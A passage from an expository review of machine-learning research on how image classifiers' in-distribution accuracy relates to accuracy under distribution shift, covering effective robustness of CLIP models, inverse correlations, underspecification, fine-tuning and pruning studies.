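| OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP | LAION | 22.59 | 1.30 |
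| OpenCLIP | YFCC | 5.98 | 1.26 |
| CLIP models from the makers of SLIP | YFCC | 5.35 | −1.34 |
| SLIP, which adds SimCLR training to CLIP | YFCC | 10.56 | 3.19 |
| CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet | LAION | −1.29 | 2.01 |
| WiSE-FT, which averages pretrained and fine-tuned weights | LAION | 8.29 | 4.68 |

For the LAION OpenCLIP models, the plane removes most of a large apparent gain. Their effective robustness falls from 38.92 to −1.31 points on sketches and from 39.80 to 7.49 on ImageNet-R. Some advantage remains on ImageNet-R, where 7.49 points is more than five times the average error for the fitted models.

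The remainder is hard to interpret. The OpenCLIP models trained on about 400 million pictures and the fitted LAION models on at most 15 million, so applying the plane to the OpenCLIP models requires extrapolation. The OpenCLIP models also use vision transformers, while the fitted CLIP models used ResNets. Some of the 7.49 points could reflect a bend in the relationship or the difference in architecture. The LAION OpenCLIP models had almost identical results, so they provide little more evidence than a single model would.

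SLIP is a problem for the view that training data explain everything. It used the same YFCC pictures as the CLIP models from the same makers, but its average effective robustness was 4.5 points higher, even with both reference tests. Shi and colleagues don't draw a firm conclusion, because SimCLR's distorted pictures may in effect change the training distribution. They have a similar doubt about WiSE-FT, which was still 10.21 points above the plane on sketches. But if every successful training method counts as a change of distribution, the claim that only data matter can't be tested.

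The plane also made some predictions worse. For LAION models fine-tuned on ImageNet, the average error on sketches rose from 4.78 to 7.50 points.

### Artefact or real benefit

Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models have no more effective robustness than standard classifiers, and that the earlier gains came from using ImageNet as the only reference test. But a plane can fit just as well when training on web data has a real benefit.

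Suppose the YFCC model in the invented example has a shifted logit of 1.0 instead of 0.5, so that it scores 73.1% on the shifted pictures while the ImageNet model still scores 62.2%. Subtracting 0.5 from each model's YFCC logit now predicts both results exactly. This formula is also a plane, with a weight of 0 on ImageNet accuracy and 1 on YFCC accuracy. Against this plane, both models have zero effective robustness, even though one is 10.9 points more accurate on the shifted pictures and their accuracies on the two ID test sets are simply swapped.

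This happens because two parallel lines always lie in a common plane. Mixtures wouldn't expose the problem if their home advantages and their benefit on the shifted pictures both changed in proportion to the mixing ratio. The fitted weights are more informative than R-squared, since they were equal in the original example and very unequal in this one, while R-squared was 1 in both.

In the separate plots, a pure home advantage should put each group on top when the horizontal axis comes from the other group's source, as happened on ImageNetV2. A real benefit from YFCC would widen the gap on the ImageNet axis and narrow or close it on the YFCC axis. On ImageNet-R, Shi and colleagues found that YFCC models did better than ImageNet models at a given ImageNet accuracy and about as well at a given YFCC accuracy, which looks more like the modified example. Unequal home advantages probably don't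 explain why ImageNet-R differs from ImageNetV2, because the reference tests came from the same two sources for both. The artefact explanation is convincing for ImageNetV2, but on ImageNet-R the YFCC axis may hide a real difference.

### What the web test sets measure

For LAION, one likely source of such a difference is the number of sketches, paintings and other renditions on the web. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024) estimated that renditions make up 7.9% to 13.9% of a deduplicated LAION collection, a far larger share than in ImageNet. A test set drawn from LAION probably contains some too. LAION accuracy would then partly measure the skill that ImageNet-R tests, and controlling for that accuracy would remove some of the benefit the comparison is meant to detect.

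Their experiments show how much that skill depends on having renditions in the training data. The table gives average accuracy on their cleaned test sets for CLIP models, each trained on one of three sets of about 57 million pictures.

| Training pictures | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural pictures, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
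| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing part of the training set more than doubled accuracy on renditions but hardly changed accuracy on natural pictures. In a separate comparison on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, models trained only on natural pictures had as much effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION data, but they had much less on renditions.

Someone who needs a model for sketches benefits from this training whether or not the result counts as robustness. But Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their shifted test sets may no longer be OOD for web-trained models. Their method assumes that the two ID test sets are closer to each other than to the shifted sets, and it is more plausible that sketches are far from ImageNet than that they are far from LAION. A LAION test set restricted to natural photographs would be a cleaner control, because it could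 measure the advantage of being tested on data from a model's own training source without also measuring skill with renditions.

A further difficulty is that Shi and colleagues labeled the web test sets automatically from YFCC tags and LAION captions, using the same kind of class-name matching as Fang and colleagues. They then took 50 pictures from each class that had at least 100, which gave 22,550 YFCC pictures in 451 classes and 20,400 LAION pictures in 408 classes.

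Text matching will produce some wrong labels, and these may not affect all models equally. A picture of a Jaguar car could be labelled as the animal. A CLIP model trained on similar captions might give the same wrong answer and be marked correct, while an ImageNet classifier that answered "sports car" would be marked wrong. The LAION models' home advantage would then partly reflect skill at reproducing captions. Shi and colleagues say that human labelling could improve the test sets, but they consider the automatic labels good enough to give reasonable results. Relabelling even a small sample by hand would show whether the errors favour the web-trained models.

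Blur and compression are already common in web pictures, so the newer benchmark *LAION-C* uses six other kinds of distortion designed to be unfamiliar even to web-trained models. These were difficult for many of the models tested in 2025, but the best models matched or outperformed the best human observers. This suggests that recent progress on distorted pictures does not come only from having seen the same distortions in training.

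### When the training data are unknown

The procedure requires knowing what every model trained on, since each source needs its own test set. OpenAI has not released the training data for its original CLIP models, so Shi and colleagues could not test the explanation directly on them and used open versions of CLIP instead. The procedure could in principle handle more than two sources, with one predictor for each, but fitting the predictors well would require training many more models.

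Adding a second reference test can change the ranking of models trained on a single dataset. Shi and colleagues compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. For LAION models on ImageNetV2, τ was −0.49 between the ranking from LAION accuracy alone and the ranking from the plane. They recommend using both methods and do not intend the plane to replace the ordinary line when all the models share the same training data.

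Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024) objected in *LCA-on-the-Line* that the procedure requires several evaluation runs. They proposed a measure that needs only ImageNet and doesn't depend on knowing the training data. It takes a model's mistakes on ImageNet and averages the distance between the wrong answer and the true class in WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a tree. The distance is based on the two classes' lowest common ancestor (LCA), so calling a cat a dog counts as a smaller mistake than calling it a car.

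Across 36 models trained on ImageNet labels and 39 that also learned from text, ImageNet accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNet-R with an R-squared of 0.020 and on ObjectNet with an R-squared of 0.273. With LCA distance, which measures how far a model's mistakes are from the right answer, as the predictor, R-squared was 0.779 and 0.915. For example, a ResNet-50 scored 73.3% on ImageNet and 36.1% on ImageNet-R, while a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image network scored 57.9% and 56.2%. The CLIP model had the lower LCA distance, at 6.33 compared with 6.54.

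The results do not show that a single measure can replace the reference tests. On ImageNetV2, R-squared was 0.962 with accuracy but 0.339 with LCA distance. The high values on the other test sets come from pooling two very different groups of models, so some of the correlation could arise because LCA distance differs between the groups. The same concern applies to LAION accuracy in the plane.

The choice of shifted test set can also favour one group. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, point out that researchers have typically designed these test sets around the misleading cues that ImageNet models rely on, while CLIP models may rely on different ones. Their test set, CounterAnimal, contains photographs of animals in common and unusual backgrounds. CLIP models lost considerable accuracy on the unusual backgrounds, and ImageNet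 models were sometimes more robust. A fair comparison between training sources may therefore need shifted pictures that are difficult for each group, as well as a reference test from each source.

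## Including checkpoints, random seeds and less accurate models

A training run produces many models before the final one, and a different random seed would produce others. Researchers usually plot only some of these, often the ones with the highest ID accuracy. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) argue in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that this selection has hidden inverse correlations, in which models with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy. They report such patterns on several datasets, including the hospital data on which Miller and colleagues had found no clear linear trend.

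### How higher ID accuracy can go with lower OOD accuracy

ID and OOD accuracy can be inversely correlated when a feature helps on the ID data but misleads on the OOD data. For example, two classes of object might each appear against a different kind of background, with the backgrounds swapped in the OOD images. The more a model relies on the background, the better it does on the ID test and the worse it does on the OOD test.

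Some invented numbers show how this could happen within one training run. A linear classifier gives weight 1 to a feature of the object, weight w to a feature of the background, and a total weight of n to features unrelated to the class. Every feature has a standard deviation of 1. The object feature has a mean of ±1 in both test sets. The background feature has a mean of ±0.5 in the ID data, and its sign flips in the OOD data. Then

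Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) = (1 + 0.5w) / √(1 + w² + n²),

Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) = (1 − 0.5w) / √(1 + w² + n²).

| Checkpoint | w | n | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0 | 1 | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| Middle | 0 | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Late | 0.5 | 0 | 86.8% | 74.9% |

On the same test sets, the early and middle checkpoints would show a positive trend, and the middle and late ones would show an inverse correlation. The late checkpoint has the highest ID accuracy that any weights can reach, so training that only minimises ID error will tend towards it. Teney and colleagues use the term "misspecification" for this conflict between the training objective and OOD accuracy. They also prove that adding a misleading feature to a linear regression can lower its ID error while raising its OOD error. They put little weight on the proof because no one doubted that this was possible, only whether it happens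 with real data.

### The hospital experiment

Teney and colleagues started with ten copies of DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, which the makers of Camelyon17-WILDS had trained with different random seeds. They retrained only each network's last layer, a linear classifier, from random weights, using ten seeds and between 1 and 10 epochs (passes through the training data). This gave 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 ordinary classifiers.

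To cover more of the plot, they repeated the procedure with a method that trains 24 classifiers at once and pushes them to rely on different features. It minimises

L = L_classification + λ L_diversity,

where

L_diversity = Σ_x Σ_{i<j} ∇_h gᵢ(h) · ∇_h gⱼ(h), with h = f(x).

Here f(x) is the list of features that the frozen network computes for a training picture x, and gᵢ is one of the 24 classifiers. The gradient ∇_h gᵢ(h) measures how strongly that classifier's largest output responds to each feature. If two classifiers respond to the same features in the same way, the dot product of their gradients is large, which raises the loss. Teney and colleagues set λ to 10 and trained 24 classifiers at a time because these values gave a wide range of ID accuracies. The procedure produced another 24,000 classifiers.

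Among the ordinary classifiers, the retraining seed made little difference, but Teney and colleagues found that OOD accuracy tended to fall as the number of epochs and the ID accuracy rose, for nearly all ten networks. The effect was small, and their close-up plots cover only about two percentage points on each axis. The classifiers trained with the diversity loss spread over a much wider range. For several networks, their OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell, as in the invented example, though the pattern was not clear for every network.

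Teney and colleagues then replotted the ordinary classifiers, keeping only those retrained for 10 epochs and putting all ten networks on the same axes. The falling trends disappeared, and the points formed a vertical band much like the one Wenzel and colleagues had reported for this dataset, with nearly equal ID accuracies and very different OOD accuracies.

This replot fixes the number of epochs and pools the networks, and either change could hide the trend. Fixing the number of epochs removes most of the variation within each network. Pooling combines networks whose OOD accuracies differ from one another far more than retraining changes any one of them. Suppose that over ten epochs each network's ID accuracy rises by one point and its OOD accuracy falls by one point, along an exact line. If the networks share the same ID accuracies but their OOD levels have a standard deviation of 10 points,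 R-squared is 1 within each network and about 0.001 in the pooled plot, even with every epoch included. Adding checkpoints to a pooled plot may therefore not reveal the trend, and Teney and colleagues recommend examining checkpoints separately for each model.

### How far the criticism reaches

The charge of biased sampling is only partly fair to Miller and colleagues, who had already presented the hospital data as an exception to the line. Their ResNet checkpoints stayed on the line for CIFAR-10 and the satellite pictures, so missing checkpoints can't explain the positive trends there. Miller and colleagues also say that researchers should not work only on ID accuracy, partly because some shifts have no linear trend. But neither team tried the diversity loss on CIFAR-10, so models that use an unusual set of features could still fall off that line.

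Classifiers trained with a diversity loss may not resemble any that people would deploy. Few hospitals would choose a tumour classifier with 80% ID accuracy over one with 97% unless they had good evidence that it worked better on their own slides. The loss is also lower when two gradients point in opposite directions than when they are perpendicular, so it can push a classifier to treat a useful feature as evidence for the wrong class.

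The 1,000 ordinary classifiers avoid this objection, but their trend is much smaller. A one-point fall on the OOD test set might also come from only a few of its ten slides, and all the networks are tested on the same slides. The close-up plots are somewhat reassuring because they use a separate OOD validation set and still show the fall.

Both kinds of classifier also depend on frozen features. Teney and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody had applied this diversity method to whole deep networks, because of the amount of computation it requires.

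The inverse correlation also depends on the models sampled. Teney and colleagues note that the best published methods for the hospital data use extra knowledge about the task and exceed both the highest ID accuracy and the highest OOD accuracy in their experiments. Miller and colleagues found a strong positive trend on the same data when they varied the colours of the training patches. Not every model therefore has to trade one accuracy for the other on these two hospital test sets, and the inverse correlation applies to classifiers built on a particular set of features.

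### Five more datasets

Teney and colleagues also trained models on five other datasets, without using the diversity loss. They compared ordinary training with well-known alternatives, such as balancing the classes, blending training examples, and adjusting predictions for changes in class frequency. They ran each experiment with ten seeds and plotted the results from every epoch.

| Dataset | Task | OOD measure | Pattern |
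|---|---|---|---|
| WildTime-arXiv | Assign paper abstracts to 172 categories | Accuracy in another time period | Clear inverse correlation |
| Waterbirds | Tell two kinds of bird apart | Accuracy on the worst group | Inverse correlation |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Accuracy on the worst group | Clearer trade-off with full fine-tuning than with a retrained last layer |
| WildTime-Yearbook | Classify portraits as male or female | Accuracy in another time period | Mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the best models |
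| WildTime-MIMIC-Readmission | Predict return to hospital | Ranking quality (AUROC) in another time period | Mostly positive |

Teney and colleagues count inverse correlations on four of the five datasets, though they wrote in a May 2023 version of the paper that these appeared "to different extent". On the yearbook portraits, someone who chose the model with the highest ID accuracy would lose very little OOD accuracy. On WildTime-arXiv, the best epoch for ID accuracy was often a poor choice for OOD accuracy, and the trade-off appeared both within a single training method and between methods.

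Two of the four cases plot accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy against average accuracy. A group is a combination such as one kind of bird on one kind of background. The two axes therefore differ in metric as well as in data. A method that gives rare groups more weight in training can raise the lowest group accuracy and reduce the average even if the test pictures come from the same source. Waterbirds is also synthetic, so it is weaker evidence about natural shifts.

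Changes in class frequency could explain part of the arXiv result. Suppose there are two categories, A and B, and a model computes a score that is normally distributed within each category, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +1 for A and −1 for B. Category A makes up 80% of the ID abstracts and 50% of the OOD ones. If the model predicts A whenever the score is above −0.69, its accuracy is 88.8% ID and 78.8% OOD. If the threshold is 0, its accuracy is 84.1% on both. Between these thresholds, ID and OOD accuracy are inversely correlated, although the score is equally informative in both periods. Some of the methods in the arXiv comparison alter how often a model predicts each category, so they could produce this trade-off without changing the features the model uses.

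Teney and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate how often inverse correlations occur. They also list cases from other papers, including three tests of natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) in which Gokhale and colleagues' results show an inverse correlation. Gokhale and colleagues' question-answering tests, which had milder shifts, showed a positive correlation. The list can show that inverse correlations are not confined to one dataset, but not how frequent they are, because Teney and colleagues were looking for inverse cases when they compiled it.

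### Selecting models by ID accuracy

In the example with three checkpoints, a researcher who kept only the one with the highest ID accuracy would report 74.9% OOD accuracy and miss the earlier checkpoint that reached 84.1%. If every training run followed this pattern, the published plot would not show the trade-off.

Teney and colleagues make this criticism of *Back-to-Bones* (Angarano and colleagues, 2022), which compared network architectures on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. It found that modern architectures did better than special methods for handling them. According to Teney and colleagues, *Back-to-Bones* selected models by ID validation accuracy and trained them all for the same large number of epochs. A method that improved OOD accuracy at some cost in ID accuracy, or only early in training, could not have shown its advantage under those rules.

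They raise a similar objection to Spawrious, a benchmark of misleading correlations that Lynch and colleagues introduced in 2023. Lynch and colleagues tuned their models for ID accuracy and reported no correlation, positive or inverse, between ID and OOD accuracy. But all the methods had ID accuracies of 98% to 99%, a range so narrow that the plot could hardly have shown a trend. We can therefore infer very little from its absence about what less accurate models would do.

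Adding less accurate models helps to find a trade-off only if they lose some ID accuracy by relying less on features that mislead under the shift. A ridge regression classifier or a network trained on 1,000 pictures extends the plot to the left, but it may just be worse at the whole task. Earlier checkpoints sometimes meet this condition, and so do models trained with some methods that balance groups of examples.

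Selecting by ID accuracy is still reasonable when a developer has no labelled OOD data, since there may be no other good way to choose. A plot of models selected this way shows the OOD accuracy such a developer would get. To find out whether some models with lower ID accuracy had better OOD accuracy, researchers have to keep the models that the developer would have thrown away.

### Random seeds and underspecification

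A vertical band can appear even when no feature forces a trade-off. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models with about equally good ID results. If those models rely on different features, they may behave very differently on shifted data, and the developer can't use the ID test to choose which one to keep.

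D'Amour and colleagues detect this by varying arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, that barely change ID performance. They then compare the resulting models on stress tests, which check particular kinds of behaviour or performance on shifted data. They report evidence of underspecification in every application they studied, including computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

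They distinguish underspecification from cases where high ID accuracy requires a misleading feature. In one of their examples, a skin-lesion classifier relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks could carry information from the doctor's judgement that the rest of the picture did not contain, so the most accurate ID model would use them, and every well-trained copy would have the same fault. If the lesion alone were enough to determine the label, the training data might not favour either the lesion or the ink, and different seeds could lead to different faults.

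Underspecification spreads the points vertically on the plot, while a misleading feature that improves ID accuracy can make them slope downwards. The hospital experiment shows both effects. The ten DenseNets differ only in their original seed and have similar ID accuracies, but Teney and colleagues plotted some of them on an OOD scale of 45% to 70% and another on a scale of 65% to 90%. Retraining a given network's last layer for longer slightly lowered its OOD accuracy.

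Teney and colleagues also cite McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), who studied the language model BERT. Versions trained with different random seeds had similar accuracy on MNLI, a standard test of natural language inference, but their accuracy on HANS, a harder test, varied widely. This is evidence that the problem was not confined to images, though BERT is old by current standards.

The effect of the random seed depends on the distribution shift. In the CIFAR-10.2 plot by Miller and colleagues, each point is a single training run and R-squared was 0.997, so different seeds can't have moved models far from the line. But on the hospital data, a researcher who trains each architecture only once could easily mistake a lucky seed for a better architecture.

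Averaging ten independent runs of each architecture would reduce the standard deviation due to the seed by about two-thirds. This would make architectures easier to compare, but a hospital that installs one model gets that model's accuracy, not the average, so a plot should also show the individual runs.

### Robustness gained and lost during fine-tuning

Whether a pretrained model lies above the line can depend on when fine-tuning stops. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues measured effective robustness after every epoch in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021). Some networks were pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, and others were pretrained on Google's much larger JFT collection and fine-tuned on ImageNet. Effective robustness generally rose to a peak during fine-tuning and then faded. Networks trained from random weights showed no significant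 effective robustness at any point.

This is not an inverse correlation, because ID and OOD accuracy both continued to rise while effective robustness fell. The baseline that Andreassen and colleagues fitted for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 shows how that can happen. It predicts

logit(acc_OOD) = 0.8318 logit(acc_ID) − 0.4736.

Suppose a model has 85% ID accuracy and 77% OOD accuracy halfway through fine-tuning, and 95% and 88% at the end. The baseline predicts OOD accuracies of 72.5% and 87.8%, so effective robustness falls from 4.5 points to 0.2. The final model is still the better choice for someone who needs accuracy on the shifted pictures, because it is 11 points more accurate on them.

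Andreassen and colleagues found that the peak was higher for larger networks and for networks pretrained on larger and more varied data. Fine-tuning on only the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 training images gave higher effective robustness than fine-tuning on 5,000 random ones, but lower ID accuracy. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the largest JFT network had no effective robustness left on ImageNetV2, though it kept some on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. The same checkpoint can therefore lie on the line for one shift and above it for another.

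These models' mistakes also changed. At its peak, the largest JFT network often correctly classified pictures that more accurate models got wrong, which violates Mania and Sra's ordering condition. It correctly classified 237 of the pictures that every model in the reference collection had missed, about 10% of them. By the end of fine-tuning, its mistakes were much more like those of the other models. A fine-tuned CLIP model still made unusual mistakes even though its effective robustness was close to zero, so unusual mistakes alone do not put a model above the line.

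The loss may occur because fine-tuning makes a network forget what it learned in pretraining. Andreassen and colleagues tested this by mixing ImageNet pictures into the CIFAR-10 fine-tuning of a ResNet-18. Without them, the network's ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39% by the time it reached 92% on CIFAR-10. Adding them kept ImageNet accuracy at 63% but didn't improve effective robustness. Retaining the original classes and changing the order of easy and hard examples didn't prevent the loss either.

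These results are consistent with those of Miller and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 checkpoints came from ResNets trained from scratch. Intermediate checkpoints add little variety to a CIFAR-10 plot of models trained from scratch, but can add a lot to one that includes pretrained models.

The fine-tuning method also matters. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares seven methods on six kinds of training images, including infographics and quick drawings. The average OOD robustness score was 73% with full fine-tuning and 61% when only the last layer was trained. All the methods except last-layer training gave similar results. Teney and colleagues retrained only last layers in their hospital experiments, so those results may not apply to fully fine-tuned networks. However, full fine-tuning does not reliably remove the trade-off, and on CivilComments it made it more pronounced.

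A researcher who claims that a new fine-tuning method preserves robustness should therefore compare it with ordinary fine-tuning at the same ID accuracy, using checkpoints from both runs. If the new method simply learns more slowly, its final model may have the same effective robustness as an earlier checkpoint of the ordinary run.

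## Widening the range of training recipes and tasks

Much of the evidence comes from a fairly small number of dataset pairs. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) used many more tasks and models. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks, tested them on 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, and found a clear rising trend on only some of the pairs. The scatter on the others could come from the networks, the tasks or both.

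### Four patterns across 172 dataset pairs

The pairs come from 36 datasets, which Wenzel and colleagues grouped into ten tasks. Datasets in the same task have the same classes but differ in, for example, artistic style or camera location. Wenzel and colleagues took nine networks pretrained on ImageNet, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, and fine-tuned each on one dataset at a time. They tested each fine-tuned network on held-out pictures from that dataset and on the OOD data for the same task.

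They also varied the learning rate, the length of training, the distortions applied to the training images, the amount of training data, and whether fine-tuning changed all the weights or only the last layer. Their scatter plots include only networks with all weights fine-tuned on the full training set. With nine networks, two learning rates, two training lengths and three distortion schemes, each plot has at most 108 points. The collection is large mainly because it covers many datasets.

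The table shows the four patterns, with example pairs from *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. DomainNet and PACS contain pictures in several styles, and Terra Incognita contains wildlife photographs from four camera locations.

| Pattern | Example (ID data, then OOD data) | Also common on |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | DomainNet: clip art, sketches | OfficeHome (objects in four styles), satellite images |
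| Vertical band | PACS: sketches, photographs | SVIRO (simulated car interiors), hospital data |
| Low horizontal band | DomainNet: infographics, quick drawings | Terra Incognita |
| No clear trend | Terra Incognita: location 46, location 38 | Other Terra Incognita pairs |

Some of these differences depend on the scale of the plot. Wenzel and colleagues plotted raw accuracies, so OOD accuracies of 1% and 4% both look like zero. On the probit scale, 1% and 4% are as far apart as 50% and 72%. This may explain why they say that all the DomainNet pairs show a clear relationship, even though they use one of those pairs as their example of a low horizontal band.

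The vertical bands on SVIRO may also hide a trend. Across the dataset's ten car models, DenseNet averaged 95.3% ID and 72.6% OOD, ResNet-50 averaged 97.5% and 75.6%, and DeiT averaged 98.6% and 78.1%. MLP-Mixer did worse on the OOD data than this trend suggests. The line from DenseNet to DeiT has a slope of 1.7 in raw accuracies but 0.33 on the probit scale.

Wenzel and colleagues reject the idea that vertical bands appear only because the ID data are so easy that good and bad networks score alike. They argue that if this were the reason, the same networks should do best on every OOD dataset, but the ranking looked largely random. The SVIRO averages suggest that the ranking is not entirely random on that task, though averaging may hide real differences between individual pairs.

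### How much of the scatter comes from the tasks

Wenzel and colleagues used almost the same grid of networks and settings on every task, so differences between the plots probably come mostly from the data. The comparison is even better controlled for networks fine-tuned on the same dataset, because the same weights appear in several plots with different OOD data.

Wenzel and colleagues found a trend on the satellite and wildlife-camera data and wide scatter on the hospital data, matching Miller and colleagues' earlier results on the same tasks. Before any fine-tuning on the new tasks, the nine pretrained networks also fell almost perfectly on a line under the usual ImageNet shifts. Their architectures and pretraining therefore don't produce scatter on every shift.

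Even so, a task includes a training set, and the same settings may suit one training set better than another. Wenzel and colleagues say that most points outside the dense parts of their plots are networks whose training did not converge. A few failed runs can extend a line towards the origin or make a compact group look scattered. The study also can't show the effect of very different pretraining data, because all nine networks were pretrained on ImageNet or the larger collection it was drawn from.

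Teney and colleagues suggest that mild shifts produce rising lines and severe ones produce low horizontal bands. Wenzel and colleagues tested a related idea. They measured each task's difficulty by the average loss of accuracy under the shift, as a share of ID accuracy, and found no clear relationship between difficulty and the strength of the correlation. Researchers therefore can't use the size of the accuracy drop to predict whether a line will appear.

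Across all tasks, the rank correlation between ID and OOD error averaged 0.49. The four patterns suggest that this average reflects a mixture of strong and absent correlations rather than a moderate correlation everywhere. Wenzel and colleagues saw no falling trends and advise developers to focus on reducing ID error. However, Teney and colleagues reproduced the vertical band on the hospital data by pooling networks that individually showed falling trends. Accuracy on a different OOD dataset from the same task predicted OOD accuracy better than ID accuracy did, so a developer who has labelled data from a second shift should use it.

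### Wider recipes on fixed tasks

Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, used few architectures but a much wider range of training settings. They trained more than 20,000 models on ten benchmarks, most of them image datasets, with five optimisers. Three were forms of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The other two, Adam and RMSProp, are adaptive, which means they adjust the step size separately for each weight. They used an automated search to find settings with high ID validation accuracy, and kept the models trained during the search.

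On the probit scale, the relationship between ID and OOD accuracy took three forms. OOD accuracy rose linearly with ID accuracy on DomainNet. On PACS and most of the other benchmarks with unfamiliar styles or locations, it rose faster at high ID accuracies. On CivilComments, the toxic-comment test, it levelled off. The trend across a broad collection of models can therefore be regular but nonlinear.

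The optimiser also mattered. Among models with high and similar ID accuracy, those trained using SGD with momentum (which carries part of each step into the next) had higher OOD accuracy than those trained using Adam on 11 of 12 tasks. But Naganuma and colleagues compared models within ID accuracy bins ten percentage points wide. If the SGD models in a bin were near its top and the Adam models near its bottom, much of the difference in OOD accuracy could come from the difference in ID accuracy.

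The size of the effect varied greatly between datasets. The best OOD accuracy on PACS was 89.6% with SGD and 89.3% with an adaptive optimiser, while on CivilComments it was 60.1% with SGD and 46.8% with an adaptive optimiser. Miller and colleagues had changed the learning rate and weight penalty on CIFAR-10 without moving models off the line, so whether the recipe matters seems to depend on the task.

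The result reversed on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colours become misleading under the shift. The best adaptive model scored 89.3% and the best SGD model 40.6%. Naganuma and colleagues suggest that the adaptive optimisers memorised the training digits instead of learning the colour rule. However, because some of the labels are deliberately wrong, a model that learned the correct rule could score only 85%. The 89.3% therefore probably doesn't show better recognition of digits, especially as Naganuma and colleagues chose the best models by their OOD accuracy.

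In *Model Ratatouille*, Ramé, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) varied what networks learned between pretraining and the final task. They started with copies of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned some of them on DomainNet. They then fine-tuned all the copies on three OfficeHome styles, averaged the weights of eight copies to make each combined model, and tested on the fourth style, art. Across combined models with different shares of copies first fine-tuned on DomainNet, ID and OOD accuracy showed no correlation.

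Ramé and colleagues argue that copies with different training histories disagree more about the art than about the familiar styles, so averaging them helps more on the art. OOD accuracy was highest when about half the copies had first trained on DomainNet. This pattern differs from the clear trends that Wenzel and colleagues found on OfficeHome. However, Ramé and colleagues used one architecture and probably covered a narrow range of ID accuracy, which would make a broad trend hard to see. They also trained on three styles, whereas Wenzel and colleagues trained on one.

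In a larger benchmark, Ramé and colleagues trained 20 networks for each method. On Terra Incognita, averaging all 20 gave 51.8% OOD accuracy, while averaging only those selected by ID validation accuracy gave 49.2%. On PACS, the same selection raised OOD accuracy from 89.5% to 90.5%. Selecting by ID accuracy can thus remove useful variety on one task and help on another.

Pruning, which removes some of a network's weights, can change the relationship more sharply. *Models Out Of Line* (Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2022) used three architectures on CIFAR-10 and removed between 50% and 95% of the weights. Some methods prune a trained network, while others look for a good smaller network among random starting weights. The table shows slopes and R-squared values on the probit scale, each averaged over separate lines for the three architectures.

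| Test pictures | Slope, trained networks | R-squared, trained networks | Slope, random starting weights | R-squared, random starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Changed brightness | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Pixelation | 0.73 | 0.44 | −0.31 | 0.33 |
| Random noise | 0.55 | 0.16 | −1.16 | 0.47 |

Both the data and the recipe matter. The same trained and pruned networks follow a line when brightness changes but scatter under random noise. On the noisy images, changing the pruning method changes the average slope from positive to negative. Each line covers only one architecture and one kind of pruning, so the individual slopes may be quite uncertain.

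Fridovich-Keil and colleagues looked for a better predictor than ID accuracy. They used a Fourier transform, which represents a picture as a sum of waves with different frequencies. They gradually replaced the strengths or positions of these waves with those from another picture and measured how the model's predictions changed. They also measured how sensitive each model was to small changes in the pixels.

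None of the eight measures Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared was consistently the best predictor of OOD accuracy. ID accuracy was best for trained and pruned networks under changed brightness. For a third kind of pruning, sensitivity to pixel changes had an R-squared of 0.75 under pixelation, compared with 0.61 for ID accuracy. They also tested 66 ImageNet models, 33 of which blended the weights of zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP models. For those blends, some of the wave-based measures predicted OOD accuracy much better than ID accuracy did. However, with eight measures and small groups of models, some measures may have come out best by chance.

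### Curves that look straight

Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, trained 500 models on each of six datasets, varying the architecture, training length and other settings. Each dataset had a majority and a minority subpopulation. In one, most cats were indoors and most dogs outdoors, so outdoor cats and indoor dogs were the minority. The minority made up half of the OOD data but typically 10% of the ID data.

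If M is accuracy on the majority and m is accuracy on the minority, then

acc_ID = 0.9M + 0.1m,

acc_OOD = 0.5M + 0.5m.

Both scores therefore depend on M and m. If M rises from 80% to 90% while m falls from 50% to 45%, ID accuracy rises from 77% to 85.5%, and OOD accuracy still rises from 65% to 67.5%. When ID accuracy rises, OOD accuracy falls only if m falls by more than M rises. A plot of ID and OOD accuracy can thus hide a drop in minority accuracy. Liang and colleagues also plotted m directly against M.

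The points fell close to a curve, which Liang and colleagues call a moon shape. Plotted on the probit scale, the relationship was still curved for the three datasets with misleading features but became linear for the other three. Similar curves appeared for networks trained from scratch and for three methods meant to improve robustness, so the curvature did not come from one unusual recipe.

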